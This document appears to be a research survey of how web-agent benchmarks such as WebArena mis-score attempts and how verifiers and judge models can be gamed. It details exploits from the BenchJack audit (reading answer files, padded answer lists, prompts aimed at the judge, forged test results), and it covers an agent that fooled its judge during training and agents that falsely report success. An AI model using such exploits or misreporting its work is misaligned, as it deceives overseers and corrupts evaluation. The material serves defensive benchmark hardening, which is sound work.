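Several teams have reviewed attempts or tasks that WebArena scored as failures. To estimate the highest score an agent could reasonably reach, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WebChoreArena*, ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 684 tasks that don't use the map. All three agents failed the same 229 tasks. The researchers reviewed these and found annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, in 75 and evaluation problems in another 59. The faulty tasks are about a fifth of the 684, so the team estimates that scores will stall at around 80%.

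In one of the faulty tasks, the user asks for the highest-rated product under $20 in a category. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and failed, because the stored answer is that the site can't sort by rating and has too many products in that category.

An error like this fails an agent that buys a suitable product and probably passes one that gives up for the stored reason. If the agent gives up in one attempt in a training group and buys a 100%-rated product in the others, the algorithm reinforces giving up. An agent could therefore exceed the estimated 80% limit by learning the wrong reference answers, though this would make it worse at serving users.

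Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked individual attempts instead of tasks. They sampled 150 published trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every trajectory, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. Of the 23 WebArena failures, five (21.7%) were false fails. In one of them, the agent had correctly listed the five posts among a forum's top ten that recommended a single book.

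With only 23 attempts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from WorkArena, which checks the records in a business system, but 8 false fails among 57 from OSWorld, which checks the final state of a computer. A checker that inspects the state instead of the answer can still reject a valid solution that its author did not expect.

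*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete of these reviews. The team ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a subset that people had already verified. They used four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps. The agent kept a structured memory of its progress in every setting, and in two it also received written guidance on how to do the task. Reviewers then examined each failure, trusting the site's records and screenshots over the agent's own account.

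| Setting | Passes before review | Successes after review | Share of successes the checker had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 19.7% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 19.0% |

The review found 47 successful attempts that the checker had marked as failures. Correcting these errors raised the success rate by between 5.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Overall, the checker had failed about one successful attempt in five. The causes included answers in an unexpected format, changes to the site that the check missed, and attempts that reached the right result but stopped in the wrong way.

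These errors can also distort comparisons between agents. Without guidance, the agent appeared to do worse with ten extra steps, passing 43 tasks instead of 49 under the original scoring. After the review, the difference was only one task. At 15 steps, guidance had no apparent effect on the original score but added three successes after the review. A gain that small could easily be chance.

### Why the reviews miss false passes

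All three teams reviewed only attempts that had been marked as failures, so they could not detect an attempt that had wrongly passed. Dong and colleagues say this about their own sample. The corrections in the table can therefore only raise scores, and they assume that every original pass was a real success.

This leaves out false passes, which matter more for training because they did far more harm than false fails in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Zhu and colleagues looked for false passes and estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. That is close to the understatement that Gan and colleagues measured, but the two figures should not be subtracted from each other because they come from different agents and tasks.

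Even if the errors canceled out in an average score, they would still affect training. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts are false passes and another 10 are false fails. The measured success rate is then correct, but the algorithm receives the wrong reward for 20 attempts. To estimate the missing error rate, reviewers would have to judge a random sample of passes against the original requests, without seeing the checker's verdicts. The sample should include passes from agents trained on the checker, since those agents have had the most opportunity to find its flaws.

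### The repairs in WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified* audits all 812 tasks and introduces new checks. It keeps the websites, clarifies vague instructions and corrects reference answers. It also replaces phrase matching with comparisons that account for the data type, adds checks of the site's underlying state, and requires agents to answer in a fixed structure.

The project's documentation, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, works through a task that asks for the monthly number of successful orders from January to May 2023. The agent has to return a structured record with these fields:

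- the type of work it did (retrieving information, changing something or navigating)
- a status, which is either success or a particular kind of error
- the data, here a list of five months with their order counts
- details of any error

The software first converts the values to a standard form, so "Jan" becomes "january" and 12 becomes 12.0. It then compares the whole record with the reference. An agent no longer fails for abbreviating a month, and it should no longer pass by returning three years of order counts just because they include the right numbers. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so the same record always gets the same score.

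The status field makes it harder for an agent to pass by doing nothing, because an empty reply is not a valid record. The agent must also report why an impossible task failed, for example that no such item was found or that the agent lacked permission. But an agent that always reported "not found" would presumably still pass the tasks for which that is the right status.

The field for the type of work prevents another kind of false pass. On some tasks that ask for information, the original checker tested only whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent could pass without reporting what the page contained. The new check also requires the agent to give retrieval as the type of work in that field.

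For tasks that involve navigation or changes to a site, the software reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the site, which records each request, its address, and whether the server accepted it. A new page layout would not break this check, whereas it could break one that searches for text in a particular place on a page. Researchers can also rescore an old run from its log without restarting the websites.

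However, this method assumes that the agent uses a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent that sends commands directly to the sites' programming interfaces. Some of the new checks did not suit such an agent, so the researchers kept the clarified instructions but went back to WebArena's original checks of the answer and the final state.

*WebArena Verified* reports that the repairs reduced false fails by about 11% on the one baseline agent it evaluated. This could be a relative reduction, which would leave roughly nine in ten false fails and be a modest gain for an audit of every task, or a drop in percentage points, which would be a much larger gain. The figure doesn't cover false passes, so the only evidence of the repairs' effect on those is the design and examples like the navigation error.

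Other developers have extended the old rules instead of replacing them. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks on older versions of websites, adds forbidden phrases, numerical matching and list matching to WebArena's text checks. It can also restrict a yes-or-no check to the first sentence of an answer, so that a later explanation doesn't affect the result. Forbidden phrases can catch an agent that lists several possible answers, but only if whoever wrote the task guessed which wrong ones it would list.

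### Agents trained on the checker

WebArena's checks could serve as a reward from the start, and Zhou and colleagues call them reward functions in their paper. Wei and colleagues used them as the pass-or-fail reward for WebAgent-R1. Besides the small Qwen model described earlier, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Its success rate on the 165 test tasks rose from 8.5% before this training to 20.6% after imitation learning and then 44.8% after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger general model, scored 39.4% without training on the tasks.

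The next table gives the success rate on each site after imitation learning and then after reinforcement learning.

| Site | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 42.1% → 26.3% | 36.8% → 47.4% |
| GitLab | 16.7% → 53.3% | 6.7% → 56.7% |
| Store management | 22.9% → 48.6% | 20.0% → 57.1% |
| Map | 26.9% → 26.9% | 33.3% → 23.1% |
| Shop | 11.1% → 24.4% | 17.8% → 44.4% |
| All tasks | 20.0% → 33.9% | 20.6% → 44.8% |

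Both models improved greatly on GitLab and the store-management system, but neither improved on the map. Each site has at most a few dozen test tasks, so the smaller changes, including the Qwen model's decline on the forum, may be due to chance.

Gains this large probably reflect real improvement in using the sites, but it is hard to say how much. The 165 test tasks are the verified ones in WebArena-Lite, but the agent trained on the other 647, which had not gone through that verification. If those tasks contain faults at the rate Miyai and colleagues found, about 130 could give the agent a misleading reward. Each WebArena template also produces 3.3 tasks on average, so many test tasks probably closely resemble a training task.

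Wei and colleagues mention no shortcut in their description of how training progressed. They tracked the reward, the length of the agent's output and the number of steps it took. The reward rose quickly, levelled off, and then rose again more slowly. These measurements would not show whether an agent had learned to find the right customer or to copy the customer list. Having people review the runs that passed would show this, particularly on tasks with required phrases.

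WebRL instead trains a separate model to score attempts at new tasks written by GPT-4. With the same Llama model, it completed 42.4% of tasks, only about four tasks fewer than WebAgent-R1, so these results don't establish that rule-based rewards work better than rewards from a model. The rules are simpler to use because the benchmark already includes them, but they limit training to tasks for which someone has written a check.

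Hosting is another limit, because each attempt that changes a site needs its own clean copy or a reset. In February 2026, ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* announced versions of the WebArena sites that need up to 92% less disk space, which should make it easier to run many copies at once for training. The corrected checks could serve as the reward, although an agent may still learn to exploit any remaining errors.

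### Scores in late 2026

The highest WebArena scores are now close to both the human result and the estimated limit of 80%. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists WebTactix first with 74.3%, followed by OpAgent with 71.6% and ColorBrowserAgent with 71.2%. OpenAI's Operator scored 58.1% in January 2025. The top three results date from December 2025 to February 2026, so they may understate what the newest models can do.

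Small differences between these scores mean little. WebTactix's figure leaves out 13 tasks, and counting them as failures would lower it to 73.2%. *Surfer 2* (2025) used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges for the model-based check, so its results are not directly comparable with those from the original single judge. Scores also depend on the rest of the system, not just the model. Gan and colleagues' agent, which used GPT-5.5 and was limited to 25 steps, reached only 38.2% on WebArena-Lite even after human correction, whereas ColorBrowserAgent scored 71.2% on the full benchmark with the older GPT-5.

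WebArena Verified, the repaired benchmark, has not fully replaced the original. In October 2026, *Secure-CUA* still used the original instructions and checks. *Web$hell* (2026) used WebArena Verified but could run only 789 of its tasks, because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 failed to download. The harder subset of WebArena Verified has grown from 137 tasks in the paper to 258 in the current documentation, so a score on it is meaningful only if the version is given.

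Newer benchmarks on self-hosted sites leave more room for progress. Miyai and colleagues wrote 532 long and tedious tasks for WebArena's own sites, with stricter instructions about answer format. The best GPT-5 agent they tested completed 48.3% of them, and people completed 50.2%. *WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 sites, and some of the tasks require the agent to understand audio or video. The best agent tested on it, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0%.

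## The BenchJack audit: full marks on WebArena without doing the tasks

Reviewers of WebArena mostly examined failed attempts, so they could not tell how easily an agent could pass without doing the work. Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (May 2026). Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's code and build an exploit to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. Its exploit passed all 812 WebArena tasks, though on some it had help that a real agent would not have.

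### How BenchJack builds an exploit

BenchJack directs a coding agent, in these experiments Anthropic's Claude Code, through three stages:

1. The agent maps the benchmark. It finds the official program for starting a test, the scoring code, the task files, and every point where something the tested model controls reaches the scorer.
2. It checks the code for eight known kinds of flaw and records where each one is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Ordinary code-scanning tools help with flaws that follow a fixed pattern.
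3. It writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it until it passes as many tasks as possible.

Wang and colleagues limit what an exploit can do, because a script that simply edited the scores would prove nothing. The exploit has to go through the official test procedure and the benchmark's normal agent software. It can't change the benchmark's files before the test starts, and it may rely only on what a tested model could see and do. A script replaces the language model and returns prepared actions. But the coding agent that prepares those actions has read all the scoring code, which a tested model normally has not.

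### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues based their list of flaws on reported cases of reward hacking. Six of the eight have an example in WebArena.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent and the scorer share files, a container or a process | WebArena's agent controls a browser that can reach the scorer's files |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read the reference answers | WebArena's task files contain the answers, and the browser could open them |
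| Running the agent's text as code | The scorer executes something the agent wrote | WebArena's scorer could execute text that an agent had placed in a web page |
| Unprotected judge | The agent's output can act as instructions to the judge model | WebArena pasted the agent's answer straight into the judge's prompt |
| Weak matching | The scorer accepts loose matches | A long list passes in WebArena if it includes the expected phrase |
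| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some attempts get credit without a real check | FieldWorkArena, a set of workplace tasks, checked only that the agent had sent the last message |
| Trust in the agent's evidence | The scorer relies on material the agent could have altered | WebArena's scorer accepts whatever page the agent's browser displays |
| Excessive permissions | The agent's environment allows more than the task needs | A container in AgentBench, a mixed set of agent tasks, could control the whole host computer |

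BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks for web use, desktop computing, programming and other agent work. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task produced the highest scores. BenchJack's exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit passed 300 of 903 tasks, and all 300 were database tasks.

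### The exploit on WebArena

The main flaws in WebArena were readable answer files and weak matching. Each task file contains what the checker needs, such as the reference answer, the correct final URL or the text that should appear on a page. The browser could open files on its own computer, including these. An agent asked for the customer with the most cancellations could therefore read the answer, "Samantha Jones", in the task file without visiting the store.

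An agent can pass weak matching without knowing the answer. A single prepared reply containing a long list of numbers and words such as "yes" and "no" passes many questions with one-word answers. WebArena scores 335 of its 812 tasks only by matching the text of the answer.

The perfect score is convincing for tasks scored on the answer or the final address, but much less so for tasks that change a site. On tasks with a judge model, the scripted stand-in also answered the calls to the judge and returned "correct". A real agent could not do that, but one that had read the reference answer could submit it and would probably pass anyway. For tasks that check the contents of a page, the exploit used a stub website that displayed the required text, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how an agent with only a browser could set one up. On the real site, the agent would probably have to enter the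 text itself, which for a task like posting a question on a forum is close to doing the task.

### Attack and repair

Wang and colleagues then added a second coding agent, which uses the working exploit and the list of flaws to patch the scoring code. BenchJack then attacks the patched version. The two agents repeat this until BenchJack can no longer build an exploit or fixing the remaining flaws would require redesigning the benchmark.

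WebArena's first patch moved the reference answers to separate files and stopped the browser from opening local files. It also limited the length of answers, separated the agent's answer from the judge's instructions, and stopped the scorer from running the agent's text as code. BenchJack still passed 52 tasks, because its list of numbers and short words fitted within the new length limit. By the third round it passed none. (The developers of *WebArena Verified* had dealt with this weakness separately, by replacing phrase matching.)

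The table shows the hack rate, the share of tasks that an exploit passed, for the original benchmarks and for a new attack after one round of patches.

| Benchmark | Original | After one patch |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena (network management) | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 100% | 80% |
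| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench (machine learning) | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE (long programming tasks) | 100% | 100% |

The team continued the repairs on the first four benchmarks. After three rounds, WebArena and OSWorld were at 0% and the other two were below 10%.

Most of the benchmarks that could still be exploited after patching run the agent and the scorer in the same environment. Terminal-Bench's patch enclosed the test results between secret random markers to stop agents from forging them. But the agent had full control of the container, so it could replace the program that ran the tests and put forged results between the genuine markers. Wang and colleagues found that patches worked best when the scorer read data produced outside the agent's user account, process or container. MLE-bench failed for a different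 reason. Its patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, but an agent with internet access could still reconstruct them from public datasets.

WebArena was easier to repair because its scorer already ran outside the browser the agent acts through, so the patches only had to close gaps in that separation.

### What a hack rate of 0% means

A hack rate of 0% means that BenchJack found no exploit after the last patch, but it doesn't prove that none exists. The same coding agent, Claude Code, wrote both the attacks and the patches, so a weakness that it tends to overlook could survive every round.

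The OSWorld figures suggest that the rate depends heavily on the attacker. In April, an exploit from an earlier audit by the same group scored 73% on OSWorld, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). In May, BenchJack reached 100%, probably because the exploit had improved, not because OSWorld had got worse.

The hack rate also doesn't measure false fails, since a scorer that rejected every attempt would have a hack rate of 0%. Wang and colleagues do not report how often agents that use no exploits pass the repaired benchmarks. The repair loop would not correct WebArena's wrong reference answers either, because an agent can benefit from those without an exploit.

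### Testing repairs with stronger attackers

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues addressed both problems. They repaired verifiers with one model, attacked the repaired verifiers with stronger models that had not been used for the repairs, and measured whether honest attempts still passed. They did not test a web benchmark, but their method would apply to one.

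Their system first moves the scorer to a separate environment and copies over only the files that the task should produce. A "hacker" model then reads the scoring code and looks for an exploit, and a "fixer" model proposes a repair. The system accepts a repair only if it passes three checks:

- A reviewing model finds that the repair has not removed a real requirement or changed the task.
- Known legitimate solutions still pass.
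- A new agent can solve the task without seeing the scoring code or a reference solution.

The hacker then attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds. In one task, the agent had to write a faster program for averaging numbers on a graphics processor. The hacker's program gave correct results when the verifier checked them and zeros when the verifier measured its speed. The fixer made the verifier check the timed results as well. Every timed run had the same input, so the hacker's next program computed the correct result once and reused it. The fixer then gave each run a new input.

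For Terminal-Bench, the hacker and fixer were both GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker OpenAI model. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger attackers, on 102 tasks with three attempts each. In the attack tests, the researchers told Opus 5 to get the reward without doing the task.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Original | Scorer separated | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
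| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with access to the scoring code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separating the scorer stopped most of the known exploits but had little effect on an attacker that could read the scoring code. The repairs helped against such an attacker, at an estimated cost of $1.45 per task, but Opus 5 could still cheat on 71.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. The benchmarks differ, so this figure doesn't estimate how many exploitable flaws remain in WebArena. But it makes BenchJack's 0% less reassuring, because attackers not involved in the repairs can find exploits that the repair process missed.

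The checks on repairs were essential. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three, the success rate of attacks with the scoring code fell further, to 57.5%, but the success rate of honest attempts fell to 71.2%. The version without checks would have looked better if judged only by its hack rate.

### Generating verifiers with Veritas

A repair loop needs a verifier to start from, and many tasks collected from real use have none. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, published in November, describe a system in which a coding agent writes one. The agent receives the task and the starting state of its environment, but no reference solution and no attempts to judge. Veritas adds three kinds of guidance:

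- a list of the evidence that the verifier will have when it runs
- a searchable library of 19,603 rules for fields such as finance, law and airline service, because a task may not mention every obligation
- nine principles for writing checks, such as failing an agent that only claims success and accepting correct results in an unexpected form

When the agent's messages don't match the final database, the verifier has to base its verdict on the database, much as WebArena's checks of a site's final state don't use the agent's claims.

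Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verifiers with the benchmarks' official ones, after removing tasks on which the official verifier failed their tests. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If each verifier passes half of the attempts, chance gives 50% agreement, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. A missing verdict counted as an error. On τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, Veritas scored 0.787, and the best of seven ordinary coding agents using the same model scored 0.726. On Terminal-Bench, the scores were 0.465 and 0.387, respectively. The developers had used the τ²-bench tasks while designing Veritas, so Terminal-Bench is the fairer test. They ran each configuration once, and Veritas did not lead with every model.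 With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas on all three execution-scored benchmarks they could compare.

The generated verifiers were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. More information could make this worse. When the agent had the evidence list and rule library but not the writing principles, it added checks that rejected correct work, and kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250.

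Official verifiers more often made the opposite mistake of passing incorrect work. On 23 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. On another 33, the verifier passed at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong detail. Egashira and colleagues found that false fails do less harm in training than false passes, so strict verifiers may be the safer choice. But an agent can't learn from a task if the verifier rejects every correct solution.

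Agreement with official verdicts doesn't measure resistance to cheating. Zhang and colleagues tested their generated verifiers mostly on reference solutions, empty runs and deliberately damaged results, not on attempts by an agent trying to fool the verifier. They have not yet used the verifiers to improve an agent, and none of their benchmarks involves a browser. A developer who wanted to train a web agent with such verifiers would still need to attack them first to see whether they can be fooled.

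### Would a trained agent find these exploits?

The Berkeley audit shows that high scores were possible without doing the tasks. It doesn't show that agents got their published scores this way, or that reinforcement learning would lead an agent to the same exploits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of frontier models using these exploits in normal tests, and that some of the exploits might be hard for a model to construct.

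Wang and colleagues worry because models have found other exploits unprompted. IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model, reportedly got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying fixes from the project's history. METR, an evaluation group, observed o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward hacking in more than 30% of its test runs. They also cite evidence that monitoring after the fact is unreliable, and warn that habits learned from gaming a test may carry over to other settings. NIST, the US standards agency, describes cheating on agent benchmarks as a growing problem for evaluators.

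These are good reasons to repair a benchmark before training on it, but they are weaker evidence about web agents. The examples from IQuest-Coder-V1 and METR come from programming and similar technical work, where an agent can read files and run commands as part of the job. Access to the scoring code also makes a large difference. When Zeng and colleagues asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing that code, the models found exploits for 22% of them. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the share was 53%, still far below BenchJack's near-perfect result. Even those models had instructions to cheat, and an agent in ordinary training would not.

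To use WebArena's answer files, an agent would have to find the local file for its task and open it instead of a website. An agent learning to use an online shop would rarely do this by chance, so training would have little to reinforce. Long lists of possible answers are a more realistic danger, because an agent can write them without knowing anything about the test software, and search agents have already learned to do so.

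Agents are also unlikely to be using the answer files routinely, because an agent that relied on them should pass nearly every task scored on its answer. The best published agent fails about a quarter of WebArena's tasks, and the Llama model trained directly on the checks fails more than half. Occasional use is harder to rule out from a score alone. So are list answers, since BenchJack's fixed list passed only about 6% of tasks after the first patch.

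More capable agents may depend less on chance, because an agent that recognised WebArena could look for its task files on purpose, as Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly did with BrowseComp's answer key. Developers can check for this in their own runs, because a trajectory records every address the agent opened. They can also use the 30-question checklist that Wang and colleagues published with the audit, which includes running an agent that gives only empty answers and investigating every task it passes.

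## Language models as judges of task completion

WebArena's programs can check an agent's work because the researchers run the websites. When an agent cancels an order on a real shop's site, only the shop can look up the order in its database. A program could compare the agent's answer with a stored one, but prices, stock and opening hours change, so stored answers soon go out of date. Developers who train agents on live websites therefore rely on judge models. A judge model's only evidence is the record of the attempt, part of which the agent wrote.

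### What a judge receives

All judges receive the user's instruction, but they differ in what else they receive. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges: the one from WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of tasks on real websites; WebJudge, which *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested on attempts by six web agents; and the paper's own Universal Verifier.

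| Judge | Screenshots | Actions | Final message |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 of a long attempt | No | Yes |
| WebJudge | Those a model rates most relevant to the task | Yes | No |
| Universal Verifier | Those most relevant to each requirement | Yes | Yes |

A judge that receives only the last few screenshots can miss an early mistake, such as a wrong date that the final page doesn't display, but sending every screenshot of a long attempt makes the relevant one hard to find. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final message because agents sometimes claim things that never happened. When the user asked a question, however, that message contains the agent's answer, and a judge that doesn't receive the message cannot check the answer.

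The verdict usually becomes the reward directly, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

### How often judges pass failed attempts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares language-model judges with human experts. The team collected 1,302 attempts by four agents at 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, and six experts labelled them. Most of the tasks run in dedicated test environments, but one benchmark, AssistantBench, uses live websites. When a second expert relabelled one agent's WebArena attempts, the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The team then tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the attempts.

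Precision is the share of a judge's passes that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that it passes. The table gives both for some of the judges and for the benchmarks' own rule-based checks.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav (an earlier judge design) | 52.5% | 82.4% |
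| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each judge passed had actually failed. Precision also depends on the agent's success rate, which changes constantly during training. To estimate precision at other success rates, we need the false-pass rate, which is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes.

The experts counted about 27% of attempts as successes. Out of 1,000 such attempts, 267 would be successes, and the GPT-4o judge would pass 222 of them. Those make up 69.8% of its passes, so it would also pass about 96 of the 733 failures, a false-pass rate of 13%.

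If the agent succeeds in 20% of 1,000 attempts, the judge passes 166 of the 200 successes and about 105 of the 800 failures. About 39% of the rewarded attempts are then false passes. The next table shows this share for other success rates.

| True success rate | False share of passes, GPT-4o judge | False share of passes, official rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 57% |
| 20% | 39% | 22% |
| 50% | 14% | 7% |

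This assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, which they may not once an agent trains on its verdicts.

The official rules made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting 44% of real successes. The GPT-4o agent completed 42.3% of WebArena tasks according to the experts, 25.6% according to the rules and 50.0% according to the judge. The experts ranked it above Qwen2.5-VL, but the rules ranked it below.

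The experts labelled passes as well as failures, so their labels also give an estimate of false passes in WebArena, which reviews of failed attempts alone could not provide. The published percentages imply that WebArena's rules passed 17 of 191 failed attempts (9%) and the GPT-4o judge passed 45 (24%). If an agent succeeded on 20% of its attempts, just over half of the rewards from a judge that lenient would go to failed attempts.

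The experts may themselves have been generous. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the experts had labelled as successes and counted eight as failures under their own stricter guidelines.

### Taking the agent's word

Many of the mistakes that Lù and colleagues describe happened because the judge accepted the agent's account of its own actions. In one attempt, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In a third, an agent had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the cart, and the judge described this as a purchase.

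One experiment suggests that the agent's own account strongly influences a judge's verdict. A judge based on GPT-4o mini had 64.5% precision when it received the final screenshot, and 60.7% when it received only the agent's actions and stated reasons.

Judges did far worse at spotting side effects, such as buying products that nobody requested. The GPT-4o judge flagged 92% of the attempts with a side effect, but only about 8% of its flags were correct. A penalty based on those flags would mostly punish attempts that had no side effects.

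*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, where an agent reports completing a task that it failed. The main data were 9,876 attempts on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent's last message claimed a success, such as a processed refund, that the company's database contradicted.

Advani tested whether five judge models, using five prompts, could distinguish false successes from real ones. The study measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, scored 0.640. Giving judges the full task specification, which the agent never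 had, did not raise that score.

The judges relied heavily on tone, rating attempts that ended in a confident claim as more complete than attempts that ended in an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. On AppWorld, where coding agents operate personal apps and write no closing message, the judges received only a list of the agent's calls to the apps. This test compared false successes with failures the agents had reported. The best score was 0.54, and Advani found that judges took a long list of calls as a sign of success.

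The scores on τ²-bench are so low partly because Advani used software to pick out false successes by their confident wording. The comparison with real successes therefore left out failures that an agent admits, which are much easier to recognise. But the failures that matter for training are the confident ones, since those are likely to earn a reward.

A classifier that counts words and word pairs did better than any judge, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not trained on. It could help people choose which attempts to review, but it would make a poor reward because an agent in training could learn to describe its failures in a confident style. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in this style, 20–25% of verdicts flipped, for both the classifier and the judges.

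Neither τ²-bench nor AppWorld involves a browser, and Advani leaves open whether the results extend to web navigation. The examples from AgentRewardBench suggest that web judges have the same weakness, but these examples don't measure how common it is.

Better instructions might help when judges are too lenient. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used software to write the judge's rubric. The software tests a rubric on attempts with known outcomes, writes an analysis of the judge's mistakes, and revises the rubric. The judge model doesn't change, and people can read the finished rubric.

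On τ-bench, the false-pass rate fell from 17.3% with a generic rubric to 11.5%. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper describes it as roughly half as many false passes. The change comes from three attempts (apparently nine false passes among 52 failures, down to six). The difference in overall agreement was not statistically significant.

The only web task in the study was WebShop, a simulated store. The new rubric's scores had a slightly higher rank correlation with the store's own reward than the generic rubric's (0.410 against 0.370), but the generic rubric's scores were closer to the actual reward. The study also counts any reward above zero as a success, so a judge could be marked correct for accepting a purchase of shoes in the wrong size.

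### An agent that learned to fool its judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published account of an agent exploiting a judge during reinforcement learning. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta that simulates a phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a shop. The agent uses the apps through 101 software tools, not a web browser.

Gaia2's verifier checks every state-changing action the agent takes against a list of reference actions. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, such as the wording of a message, a judge model decides whether the agent's version is equivalent to the reference.

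On search tasks, the agent has to find a fact, such as the city where most of the user's friends live. Looking things up changes nothing in the apps, so the whole reward depended on how the judge read the agent's final message with the answer.

Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as the training reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its messages, which caused the verifier to pass messages that contained no answer.

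In the published example, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It retrieved the calendar and reasoned that it could now count the events. It then sent a message with a heading for the most common contact, but where the name should have been, it wrote a long series of nested conditions for comparing counts. The judge passed the message even though it named nobody.

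To fix this, the team added a check of the message's style and used the same check for every task. It stopped this exploit in follow-up experiments, and the team reports that it prevented further reward hacking. They do not report what share of messages contained code or how much reward the agent gained from it.

The later verifier had 99% precision and 95% recall on 450 attempts that people had labelled by hand. A single judge that used the same model but received all the criteria in one prompt had 53% precision. Asking a judge several narrow questions and leaving exact details to ordinary software therefore greatly improved precision. But the 450 attempts came from various models running the benchmark, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the verifier would be with an agent trained to satisfy it.

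A web agent could plausibly learn the same trick, since many web judges also read a final message that the agent writes. In the closest documented web case, OpenWebRL used a small judge, and the reward rose while success on separate tasks suffered.

### Training the judge, voting and asking for proof

One remedy is to train the judge on the kind of attempt it will score. In 2024, WebRL trained a reward model on agents' attempts. If developers keep adding the policy's recent attempts, with correct labels, the reward model may learn to detect each new way the policy exploits it. The labels must come from a source more reliable than the reward model, such as people or a checking program, but live websites have no checking program.

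Judges trained on one kind of task can also be less accurate on others. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 labelled attempts at phone tasks for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. A judge fine-tuned on web attempts was less accurate on these than any of the general-purpose judges in their main comparison, the best of which reached 90.9%. They also trained agents using different judges as the reward. The more accurate the judge was on the labelled attempts, the better the agent trained with it performed. This is good evidence that improving a judge improves the agents trained with it, although it comes from phone tasks rather than web tasks.

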